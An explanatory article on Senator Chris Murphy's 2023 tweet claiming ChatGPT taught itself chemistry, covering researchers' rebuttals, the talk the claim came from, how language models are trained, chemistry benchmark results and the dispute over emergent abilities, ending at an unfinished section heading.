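# Senator Chris Murphy's tweet that ChatGPT taught itself chemistry, and the researchers' rebuttals (March 2023)

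## What Murphy wrote, how researchers answered, and where the claim came from

On the night of Sunday 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic US senator from Connecticut, tweeted that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry without anyone programming it to. Artificial intelligence researchers replied, some of them sharply, that this was false. Murphy answered that they were shaming policymakers over terminology to keep them from regulating. The exchange also involved wider arguments about how to describe what these systems do and whether alarming descriptions help or hinder lawmaking.

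ChatGPT is a chat service that OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, which are set during training. Within four months of the launch, most Americans had heard of ChatGPT, according to The Conversation's *ChatGPT and its AI chatbot cousins ruled 2023*. GPT-4, a newer and stronger model, came out twelve days before Murphy's tweet.

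Murphy's tweet, which Gizmodo (2023) reproduced in full, is six short sentences long. It begins by claiming that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry." Murphy then says that the chemistry "wasn't built into the model" and that nobody "programmed it to learn complicated chemistry." He attributes intent to the software, writing that it "decided to teach itself" and then "made its knowledge available to anyone who asked." He ends with a warning that names no particular danger: "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

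A reader could agree with Murphy that no engineer set out to teach ChatGPT chemistry and still deny that the program decided anything. Few of the replies drew such distinctions.

(The date varies between accounts. The Daily Beast and VentureBeat both put the tweet on Sunday night, while the copy embedded in Gizmodo's story bears the date 27 March and other reports give the day as Monday. Time zones probably account for the difference.)

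### The replies

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher and professor at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote the best-known reply. She called Murphy's description of ChatGPT "dangerously misinformed" and wrote, "Every sentence is incorrect." She added that she hoped he would learn how the system worked, how its makers had trained it and what its limits were.

Taken literally, "every sentence" covers too much. Two of the six sentences are a forecast and a judgement about readiness, and nobody could have shown either to be false in March 2023, so the objection has to rest on the other four. Mitchell gave her reasons at more length in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, a newsletter post about the episode and the days after it. She wrote that ChatGPT does not teach itself or decide to, because there is "no intentional agent inside of the chatbot", and that it is wrong to say chemistry was not built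 in, because the training data included a lot of text about chemistry. Her reasons cover three of the four factual sentences, but she did not address the claim that nobody programmed the model to learn chemistry, which is the hardest of the four to call simply false. Even Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything* conceded that developers do not specifically train such models for every task they can perform.

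Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, asked Murphy not to "spread misinformation" and wrote that countering the hype was "hard enough without politicians jumping in on the bandwagon." Grady Booch, a software engineer who developed the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for software design, replied, "That is simply not true," and urged the senator to find out more about "the reality of contemporary AI".

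Booch told The Daily Beast that Murphy was doing a disservice by circulating misinformation, but he also accused OpenAI of "behaving most unethically" because it would not disclose where its training text came from.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had advised the Biden White House on AI in 2021 and 2022 and helped write its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. According to Mitchell, he answered Murphy on Twitter much as she had. In an interview with VentureBeat, he called the senator's comments "disappointing" and said they perpetuated fear-mongering. He responded to Murphy's warning that something was coming by saying that "something is already here and we haven't been ready for it". He and Murphy agreed that the public was unready, but they differed over what it was unready for. Venkatasubramanian's example, which did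 not involve chatbots, was automated systems under which Black taxpayers face audits at three times the rate of white taxpayers.

He also made the more serious charge that the alarm over AI was "overt and organized" disinformation. He exempted Murphy, whom he thought "genuinely concerned", and admitted he did not know who was behind the campaign. His evidence was newspaper opinion pieces and a "show-and-tell" with deepfakes (synthetic imitations of real people's faces or voices) in Washington and San Francisco.

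Other Twitter users answered through Community Notes, formerly called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, other volunteers rate them, and Twitter displays a note once enough raters of differing views find it helpful. The volunteer who wrote the note under Murphy's tweet called ChatGPT "a system of averages" and a language model that can "only understand how to generate text". The volunteer added that it could "appear" to understand in the way that AI can "appear" to create images, and concluded, "It is not actual learning." The note linked to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves the text and one user's favourable rating from 20:57 UTC on 27 March (just before 5 p.m. in Washington).

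The note was a poor correction. A language model does not average texts but calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. The comparison with images is also odd, since image generators do create images. The note's author also stated flatly that none of this is learning, although the field is called machine learning. Another note, which seems from its wording to concern the same tweet, had received a rating almost five hours earlier. Its author wrote, in the text kept by Birdwatch Archive's second *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), that ChatGPT "simply returns the information it was trained on" and does not check it for accuracy. The point about accuracy is fair, but the quoted words describe a search engine. The two notes gave incompatible accounts of how the program works.

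### Murphy's answer

Several hours after the original tweet, Murphy responded, "I get it," and said it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech." But he was "pretty sure I have the premise right." He now said the premise was that handing so many human functions over to AI could be disastrous, and that "we aren't having a functional conversation about this."

The worry about outsourcing human functions is reasonable, but it wasn't in Murphy's first tweet, which described a machine that acquires knowledge on its own initiative and gives it away. His critics had attacked that description, and he left it mostly undefended while defending the worry about outsourcing, which they had not attacked.

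Murphy came closest to defending his claim in another tweet, which Mitchell quotes. He wrote that "of course" he knew that AI does not learn or teach itself "like a human", that he was "using shorthand", and that he was not talking about AI "going rogue and destroying humanity". Shorthand is a fair defense if the short statement stands for a longer, true one. "Taught itself" could stand for the statement that the model picked up some chemistry in training, though nobody had singled chemistry out. It is harder to find such a statement for "decided", and Murphy did not offer one in the passages Mitchell quotes.

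Murphy also wrote that his critics' intent was to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology" by ridiculing those who did not use the industry's terms. Mitchell found this "strange and ironic", since many of the critics, herself included, strongly favoured the transparency and accountability that Murphy was asking of technology companies. Booch's complaint about OpenAI and Venkatasubramanian's work at the White House support her point.

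She regretted her tone, writing of her reply, "I wish I had worded this more politely". The reply, which also misspelled "its", had drawn more likes than anything else she had tweeted, and many responses for and against. She explained that she had long admired Murphy, who rarely spoke about AI, and that his anger made her "feel terrible, and somewhat angry". She stood by her criticism, saying that she and the others had spoken up because a political leader had passed false claims to more than a million followers.

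Meredith Broussard of New York University, who wrote a book on bias in technology, took the dispute more lightly. She told Gizmodo that it showed a lawmaker "learning in public" and that there was nothing wrong with making mistakes along the way.

### Where the claim came from

The Daily Beast, citing an unnamed source "with close knowledge of the situation", reported that Murphy got the chemistry claim from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology. The non-profit criticises the design of social media and, more recently, of AI. Harris and Raskin had earlier been involved in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Their talk is called "The A.I. Dilemma", and the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* dates it to 9 March 2023, two and a half weeks before the tweet.

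One anonymous source is weak evidence, but two other things support the same conclusion. The first is that Murphy could have come across the slides in Washington as well as online, because the Center for Humane Technology has described showing them to heads of institutions and major media organisations there and in New York and San Francisco. (These showings may also be the "show-and-tell" that Venkatasubramanian had in mind. If so, there was a concerted effort to reach people in power, but the organisers announced it themselves, and trying to persuade people is not in itself disinformation.) The Daily Beast did not report whether Murphy attended a showing, watched the recording or heard about the talk from someone else.

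The wording is better evidence. In the talk, Harris and Raskin list abilities that they say emerged as language models grew, without anyone predicting them: arithmetic, answering questions in Persian, and guessing what another person is thinking. Harris then adds that the models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", which he believes researchers discovered only the week before. He says ChatGPT turned out to be better at research chemistry than many AI systems built for that purpose. He names no study. He also says that someone could now find out how to make nerve gas from goods sold at the hardware chain Home Depot, and that "we just shipped that ability to over 100 million people." Raskin adds that the knowledge was "just in the model" and that people found it only after release.

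| | Harris and Raskin, 9 March | Murphy, 26 March |
|---|---|---|
| How the model learned | models "silently taught themselves" | ChatGPT "taught itself"; it "decided to" |
| Level of chemistry | "research-grade", ahead of many specialised systems | "advanced", "complicated" |
| The makers' part | knowledge "just in the model", unnoticed until after release | "wasn't built into the model"; "Nobody programmed it" |
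| Who gave the public access | "we just shipped that ability" | ChatGPT "made its knowledge available" |
| Danger | instructions for nerve gas | "Something is coming" |

The phrase that annoyed researchers most, "taught itself", comes almost word for word from Harris. Raskin also uses it later in the talk, in a reworked proverb: "Teach an AI to fish, and it'll teach itself biology, chemistry, oceanography". Murphy's "wasn't built into the model" probably comes from the talk too. Harris and Raskin call the new models "Gollems", after the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore, and Harris explains the name by describing a capacity "that you didn't bake into the inanimate clay".

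The word "decided", however, does not occur in the chemistry passage; the senator, or whoever passed the claim to him, added it. The speakers also reject the idea behind it. Right after the remark about clay, Harris says he is not claiming that the models are "agentic" or have minds and goals of their own. Raskin makes a similar disclaimer later, about a chatbot's unsettling remarks to a journalist.

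The talk did make that step easy, though. Its disclaimers last a few seconds, and its images are of a golem, a "little alien" that talks to people, and a nine-year-old who stops obeying once the adults leave the room. An audience that remembered the images but not the disclaimers would believe something close to what Murphy wrote.

Murphy's version also changed who made the ability public, which was less noticed but matters as much. Harris said "we" released it, while Murphy said ChatGPT made it available itself, leaving out the company that built and released the product. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, pointed to the company's role when she told Gizmodo that the program answers the public's questions, about chemistry or anything else, "because OpenAI put that kind of interface on it." The omission was unfortunate for a senator who wanted to regulate such companies.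 Murphy's version also left out the nerve gas, the only specific harm in Harris's passage, which chemists could have checked and a legislature might have acted on.

Some of the rebuttals also altered the claim, treating it as one about sentience, the capacity for feelings or experiences. Murphy had written that the machine made a decision, which was itself open to criticism, but he had not written that it could feel. Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that "no alien intelligence is not coming for us" and warned against worrying over sentient AI. Vice likewise said that a model's adapting to new tasks did not mean it was "becoming sentient".

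## Whether ChatGPT "taught itself" and "decided"

Murphy's critics urged him to find out how ChatGPT works, and whether most of his phrases are accurate does depend on how OpenAI trained it. The training had two stages. In pretraining, the much larger stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

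### How OpenAI trained it

People first choose the text a model is trained on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers did this for GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. They started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and cut it to 570 gigabytes, filtering it by its similarity to collections they considered good. They added books, English Wikipedia and web pages gathered by following links, then decided how often training should draw on each source. The filtered web text made up over 80% of the material but only 60% of the text used in training, while training went through Wikipedia about three times.

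Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A formula called the loss measures how badly the model predicts them. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the standard version, which for a passage of *n* tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the passage, so it is zero for perfect prediction and grows quickly as *p* falls.

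Early in training, a model given the words "Table salt is sodium" might assign "chloride" a probability of 0.10, for a loss of −log 0.10, or 2.30. If training raises the probability to 0.90, the loss drops to 0.11. Counting each word as one token, the average loss for the full sentence falls by 0.44 if the losses on the other four tokens stay the same.

A separate program called an optimizer, not the model itself, makes this change by altering the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), as Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). The optimizer uses an algorithm called back-propagation to work out which weights to alter and by how much. For GPT-3, the process covered 300 billion tokens. The formula does not refer to chemistry, but the same weights are used for every passage, so an adjustment that captures a regularity, such as which elements form chlorides,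 lowers the loss on many sentences at once.

Pretraining produces a program that continues text, which is not yet a helpful assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to help make one from GPT-3. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors also ranked the model's answers from best to worst, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. Its predictions then served as scores in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely.

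OpenAI (2022) said at ChatGPT's launch that it had used the same methods, with trainers writing both the user's and the assistant's side of practice conversations. It also said that the reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The scores reflected what people liked, and nobody checked the answers against the facts. ChatGPT's knowledge of chemistry must therefore have come mostly from pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports this, since GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after training on human feedback.

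### Murphy's phrases, strictly and loosely

In the strict sense, it is false that ChatGPT "taught itself" chemistry. A self-taught chemist picks the subject, finds the books and judges her own progress, and ChatGPT did none of these things. It also did not keep learning between conversations, as the phrase might suggest. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists not learning from experience among the limitations of GPT-4 and its predecessors.

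In a looser sense, "taught itself" is right. Nobody explained chemistry to the model in pretraining or labelled its answers, since the text already contained the next token it had to predict. Researchers call this "self-supervised learning", and "taught itself" is a fairly close paraphrase. Mitchell used the term herself a few months before the tweet, in a survey of the field titled *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022).

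The Daily Beast overstated the opposite case when its reporter wrote that ChatGPT cannot teach itself anything "because it's a predictive text bot like the one on your phone". That describes ChatGPT's task, but not how much a program must learn to do it well.

Murphy's statement "It wasn't built into the model" is right if it means that no engineer coded the rules of chemical bonding or a table of reactions, but wrong if it means that the model was given no chemistry. As Mitchell pointed out, the training text contained plenty of it. The Daily Beast's reply that "all of this is, in fact, built into the model" is ambiguous in the same way. Murphy's sentence misleads mainly by leaving out the training text, which makes the chemistry seem to come from nowhere.

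Mitchell's "every sentence is incorrect" also covered Murphy's next sentence, that nobody programmed the model to learn complicated chemistry. Programmers wrote a general procedure for learning from text, which could also have been run on cookery books. OpenAI says in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it did "no specific training" for the exams it gave the model, which included chemistry exams. Mitchell is right about this sentence only if "programmed" covers any way people get a machine to acquire a skill, and few programmers use the word that broadly.

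However, OpenAI discloses in the same document that it put practice problems from a school mathematics test into GPT-4's pretraining text, and it discloses almost nothing else about that text. Neither Murphy nor his critics could know whether someone had also added chemistry problems on purpose.

Vice offered in-context learning as a different explanation for skills that nobody trained into the model. Brown and colleagues use this term for a model picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. In-context learning could explain how ChatGPT can answer a chemistry question in an unfamiliar format, but not its knowledge of chemistry, which was in the weights before anyone typed a question.

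Mitchell's point that the chatbot contains no agent applies to "decided", and Bender added in Gizmodo that the chatbot is an artefact designed by people at OpenAI. Someone who defines machine agency broadly might not accept either point as it stands, but the training procedure gives a simpler reason to reject the word. The model had no choice of subjects at any step, because people set the mixture of training text, software drew a passage about sodium from it, and the optimizer then adjusted the weights.

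Murphy could have left out "decided" without losing anything. *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, a February 2026 Harvard Gazette article about physicists working with ChatGPT, uses much the same shorthand for physics, saying that OpenAI "hadn't taught it to work on complex physics problems" and that it "simply learned while absorbing oceans of information." This is loose, but it mentions the information and doesn't say the software decided anything.

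At least one Community Notes volunteer thought the critics had gone too far. In a note of 29 March, archived in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023), the volunteer granted that "deciding" was hyperbolic or perhaps technically incorrect, but found "nothing overtly misleading" in the tweet and called the oversimplified explanations in other notes misleading instead. The criticism of the other notes is fair, but the verdict on the tweet is too kind to Murphy. A reader who believed that the program chose to study chemistry would be badly misled about who was responsible for it.

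ChatGPT's design is partly to blame for such beliefs. Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT look like a person by showing three dots while it was "thinking" and displaying its words one at a time. The second example is weaker, because the model does produce its text one token at a time. Even people wary of this way of talking sometimes use it. In her newsletter post criticising Murphy, Mitchell wrote that systems like ChatGPT "anthropomorphize themselves" by using the word "I", although human trainers had written the assistant's lines in the practice conversations.

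OpenAI's own timeline counts against the claim that ChatGPT "made its knowledge available". The model underlying ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, months before the launch. People then fine-tuned it and trained it to refuse some requests. OpenAI released it for free, saying it wanted users' feedback.

### Whether the models understand

Bender and Mitchell also went beyond the tweet in claiming that the models do not understand language. Bender told Gizmodo that people designed these systems to mimic human communication, "but not to actually understand the language much less reason." Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, agreed that the systems mimic only the form of language. Mitchell was more careful, ruling out understanding "in any human-like way".

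One argument for this view is that text gives a model the form of language without the experience that gives words their meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer use the example of "tickle", a word a model can use correctly without ever having had the sensation. They also argue that good test scores may be weak evidence of understanding. BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human performance on a test of matching statements to arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" provided clues to the correct answers. When they altered the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

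The usual reply is that predicting text well enough requires learning more than its form. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network which learns to predict text accurately is learning a model of the world the text describes, according to The Yale Review. This argument fits some predictions better than others. In the sodium example, a program can predict "chloride" just by knowing that the two words often go together, but to predict the last number in an unfamiliar calculation of how much salt a reaction yields, it needs either the arithmetic or an equivalent.

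In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so agreeing did not mean believing that ChatGPT understood language. Still, Bender had stated as fact something her field was evenly divided on. Her appeal to design also gives her little support, because training may have produced more than the designers aimed for, and they had not designed the model to do chemistry.

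Later research on the internals of LLMs gives some support to both sides. Researchers have found that LLMs represent concepts of space, time and number in orderly geometric arrangements, which seems to support Sutskever's view. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces such arrangements to symmetries in the statistics of text, and shows that they arise even in word-embedding models, which are among the simplest language models. A sceptic can reply that the arrangements are therefore just word statistics, but it is less clear why that would keep them from also representing space, time and number.

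By June 2026 Mitchell had not changed her mind about agency. She writes in The Yale Review that an LLM has no conception of itself as a self and "no self-generated desires or motivations". She is more guarded about understanding than the critics of 2023 were. She grants that language captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds, and concludes that whatever world models the systems have, if any, "are not like ours". Her evidence is that their abilities are uneven. For example, when Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. Such results are soon out of date, and they are better evidence that the models differ from people than of what the models lack.

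Mitchell also describes, with some sympathy, a proposal to think of LLMs as a cultural technology like the library or the printing press. On that view, Murphy's tweet was a category mistake, because a library isn't the kind of thing that can learn. But LLMs have done work that a library can't do. The physicists in the Harvard Gazette article had been unable to simplify a formula about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei together. A version of ChatGPT proposed the answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours.

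### Learning from its own answers

Mitchell writes in the same essay that human beings are not "passive predictors of next tokens". The phrase fairly describes a model in pretraining, but it fits less well once developers train a model on its own attempts at problems. They had done a little of this with ChatGPT, scoring its attempts by human preferences. Later they scored models' attempts by whether the answers were correct, which makes "taught itself" a better description.

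The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pretrained model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without any human examples of how to reason through them. For each question the model produced 16 answers. A program rewarded those that were correct and in the required format, and compared each reward with the rest of the group:

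$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose, ignoring format, that 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every *A* is zero and training reinforces none of them.

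During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, which nobody had shown it how to do at this stage. DeepSeek-AI, which built the model, calls this "self-evolution" and says that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". That language is about as strong as Murphy's. DeepSeek-AI also says "we simply provide it with the right incentives", which understates its role. The company supplied the questions, the means of checking answers and a base model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

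Researchers dispute how much the base model contributes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the base model could already produce the lines of reasoning used by models trained this way. It also reports that training made the good ones more frequent but often narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all. If so, the model was mostly practising reasoning it was already capable of. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, since a model gets no useful signal from a question it never answers correctly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum, a planned progression of problems.

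Training may not require human-written questions. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* has a model reason about what comes next in ordinary text and scores its prediction against the actual continuation. People still choose the text and the scoring rule, but they don't have to write problems or label answers.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, which FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built from a general-purpose model by the French company Mistral. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 14,021 samples of reasoning produced by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Many of these samples ended in wrong answers, but the researchers kept them because they wanted to pass on the habit of reasoning and because DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the tasks. They then trained the model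 by reinforcement learning on a collection of 640,730 chemistry problems. In a typical problem, the model has to propose a molecule with a given formula and certain groups of atoms, and software checks the proposal.

The model ether0 beat general-purpose models and human experts at designing molecules. In one problem it had to identify azaleatin, a plant compound it apparently could not name. It called the compound "Quercetin-C", after a related molecule, and gave the correct structure.

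Murphy's phrase "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" describes ether0 better than it describes ChatGPT, because much of ether0's skill came from practice on its own answers. But his other claim, that nobody programmed the model to learn complicated chemistry, would be much further from the truth for ether0. Narayanan and colleagues assembled 375 kinds of chemistry task to train it, wrote the rules for marking its answers, and intervened when it began proposing molecules with undesirable structures.

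## How much chemistry the models knew, and whether the ability emerged

Murphy called ChatGPT's chemistry "advanced". He was probably repeating a talk by Harris, who had called it "research-grade". Harris also claimed that ChatGPT did better at research chemistry than many AI systems built for it. Tests from 2023 support this claim for a few tasks and contradict it for others, including two that matter a great deal to working chemists.

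### Where the comparison probably came from

Harris and Raskin named no study at this point in the talk, and the Center for Humane Technology lists no sources on its page about the talk. The best match is *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, a preprint that Kevin Jablonka and colleagues posted in February 2023. They compared GPT-3 with machine-learning models that specialists had designed for chemistry, on questions ranging from the properties of molecules to the yields of reactions. GPT-3 did about as well or better, particularly when there were few examples to learn from. The link is an inference based only on the result's resemblance to Harris's claim and on the rough timing, since he believed the discovery was a week old.

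If this was Harris's source, he misreported it. The researchers used GPT-3, not ChatGPT, and they fine-tuned it on chemistry questions with the correct answers, so they did not discover chemistry that the model had taught itself. To predict solubility this way, for example, a researcher would collect molecules whose solubility chemists had already measured, write each one up as a question and answer, and train GPT-3 further on the pairs.

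The mistake was easy to make from the preprint's abstract. The researchers wrote there that they had adapted the models "by simply prompting them with chemical questions", which sounds like typing a question into ChatGPT. They wrote of "fine-tuning" instead in the abstract of the version published in Nature Machine Intelligence, Jablonka's *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*. Berend Smit, a co-author, spoke of "our GPT" in a University of Jena press release (2024), which is a fair name for a model his team had trained further.

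The study gives Harris some support. A specialised model trained on only a handful of examples starts from almost nothing, whereas GPT-3 starts with what it learned in pretraining, which seems to have helped. But this advantage may not have required much knowledge of chemistry. A follow-up study, *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science*, assumes that current LLMs have "limited chemical knowledge", yet reports that three open models much smaller than GPT-3, once fine-tuned, still beat traditional machine learning at simple classification in most cases.

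### What ChatGPT itself could do

Two months after the tweet, *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested five LLMs, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT's own model, GPT-3.5, on eight tasks that the researchers had chosen with chemists. Each task had 100 test questions, and the researchers ran each test five times because the models' answers varied.

| Task | GPT-3.5's rank among the five LLMs | How the GPT models did |
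|---|---|---|
| Translating between names and notations for a molecule | 2 | at most 8% correct |
| Predicting the product of a reaction | 3 | accuracy 70% lower than a specialised model's |
| Working backwards from a product to its ingredients | 3 | accuracy 40% lower than a specialised model's |
| Predicting whether a reaction's yield will be high | 3 | accuracy 16–20% lower than a specialised model's |
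| Choosing reagents | 1 | 40–50% correct |
| Predicting a molecule's properties | 2 | sometimes better than two standard methods |
| Designing a molecule to fit a description | 3 | sometimes better than a specialised model |
| Describing a molecule in words | 2 | sometimes better than a specialised model |

Harris's comparison therefore holds some of the time for three of the eight tasks. It fails badly for predicting reactions and planning how to make a molecule. These results rule out "research-grade" but not "advanced", which is too vague to test.

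Guo and colleagues trace many of the failures to SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). The models handled long SMILES strings poorly and did better when they could answer in ordinary words or pick from a few options. This is roughly what one would expect of a program that learned chemistry from web pages and books. An ordinary ChatGPT user would probably have gotten somewhat worse answers, because the researchers tried different prompts with worked examples and reported the best results.

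A larger test a year later found a similar pattern. *ChemEval* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on 42 tasks and found that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were good at extracting information from chemistry papers but weak on tasks that needed advanced chemical knowledge. LLMs specialised for chemistry tended to have the opposite strengths.

Part of the reason is that chemists do not write everything down. In *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2026) point out that chemistry depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to tell that an experiment is about to go wrong, and that existing data sets lack records of failed experiments. The largest open collection of chemistry text has about 75 billion tokens, 0.5% of the 15 trillion Meta used to train its model Llama 3.

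These scores are for models from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since trained much stronger ones, including ether0, but Murphy was writing about ChatGPT as it was in March 2023.

### Sudden jumps

Harris and Raskin presented chemistry as one of several abilities that had emerged as models grew. Their talk draws on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They write that such an ability therefore could not have been predicted just by extending the trend from the smaller models. Researchers look for emergent abilities by testing models of different sizes from one family and plotting their scores against size. If an ability is emergent, the scores stay at the level of guessing and then rise sharply.

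Arithmetic is the standard example of an emergent ability. GPT-3's scores on a test of short sums stayed near zero until the version with 13 billion parameters (weights), then rose. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model, did the same at 68 billion. Scores for answering questions in Persian followed a similar curve. Raskin used both examples, saying of each that the models fail as they grow until "boom", they succeed. He also said that developers had trained the models to answer questions only in English. But in the tests that Wei and colleagues report, the prompt included two solved examples, which at least showed the models what to do.

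Harris then quoted Jeff Dean of Google as saying there are "few compelling explanations" for emergent abilities, and told the audience they need not take it on faith that "nobody knows". Dean co-wrote the 2022 paper with 15 others, and right after that line they offer some explanations. A problem that takes several steps may need a network with enough layers to carry them out. A question about facts may need a model with enough parameters to store them, which would apply to much of chemistry. They also warn that a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers could make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

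### Whether the scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), built a full argument on that possibility. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer is *L* tokens long. If a test counts only perfect answers, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

For a ten-token answer, a model with *p* = 0.80 gets 11% of answers fully right. At 0.90 the figure is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Meanwhile the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 2 to 1 to 0.1, with no jump at all. A model with *p* = 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand fully right, so a test of 100 questions would usually give it zero, and it would look as though it could not do the task at all. (The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say this is false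 but close enough to reproduce the published curves.)

Real scores show the same effect. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite results for three-digit addition in which accuracy rises from 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the answers have three digits and the formula holds, the chance of getting a single digit right rises from 22% to 43% to 93%. Most of that large improvement comes between the two larger models, which differ thirteenfold in size, with none tested in between.

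Schaeffer and colleagues ran the experiment on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jump disappeared and performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a public collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

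This is strong evidence that scoring accounts for many of the published jumps, but not necessarily all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that LLMs cannot have emergent abilities.

Jason Wei, lead author on the 2022 paper, has replied that for something like arithmetic only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* That is true for anyone who has to rely on the answer. But it supports the claim that models become useful suddenly, while Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the claim that nobody could predict this. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a better point in the same article. She said their paper does not explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when, so in practice the abilities are "still unpredictable".

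Others dispute the smooth curves themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues had removed some of LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests by switching to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve even when a model has learned nothing relevant. On four-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly among the options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5 and a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The same study finds that some abilities do appear abruptly, even on continuous measures, once a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level. It proposes defining emergence by loss instead of size, and the review *Why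 are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes this proposal.

Mathematical work also gives a reason to expect some real jumps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, however its answers are scored. This confirms one explanation that Wei and colleagues suggested, though for an artificial problem. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, but in models far smaller than ChatGPT's.

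The 2025 review attributes another explanation to Lu and colleagues, that larger models improve mainly at in-context learning. That would fit the Persian case, where the prompt contained solved examples. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Most plausibly, some jumps are real, but researchers reported far more than actually occurred.

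### A stricter meaning of the word

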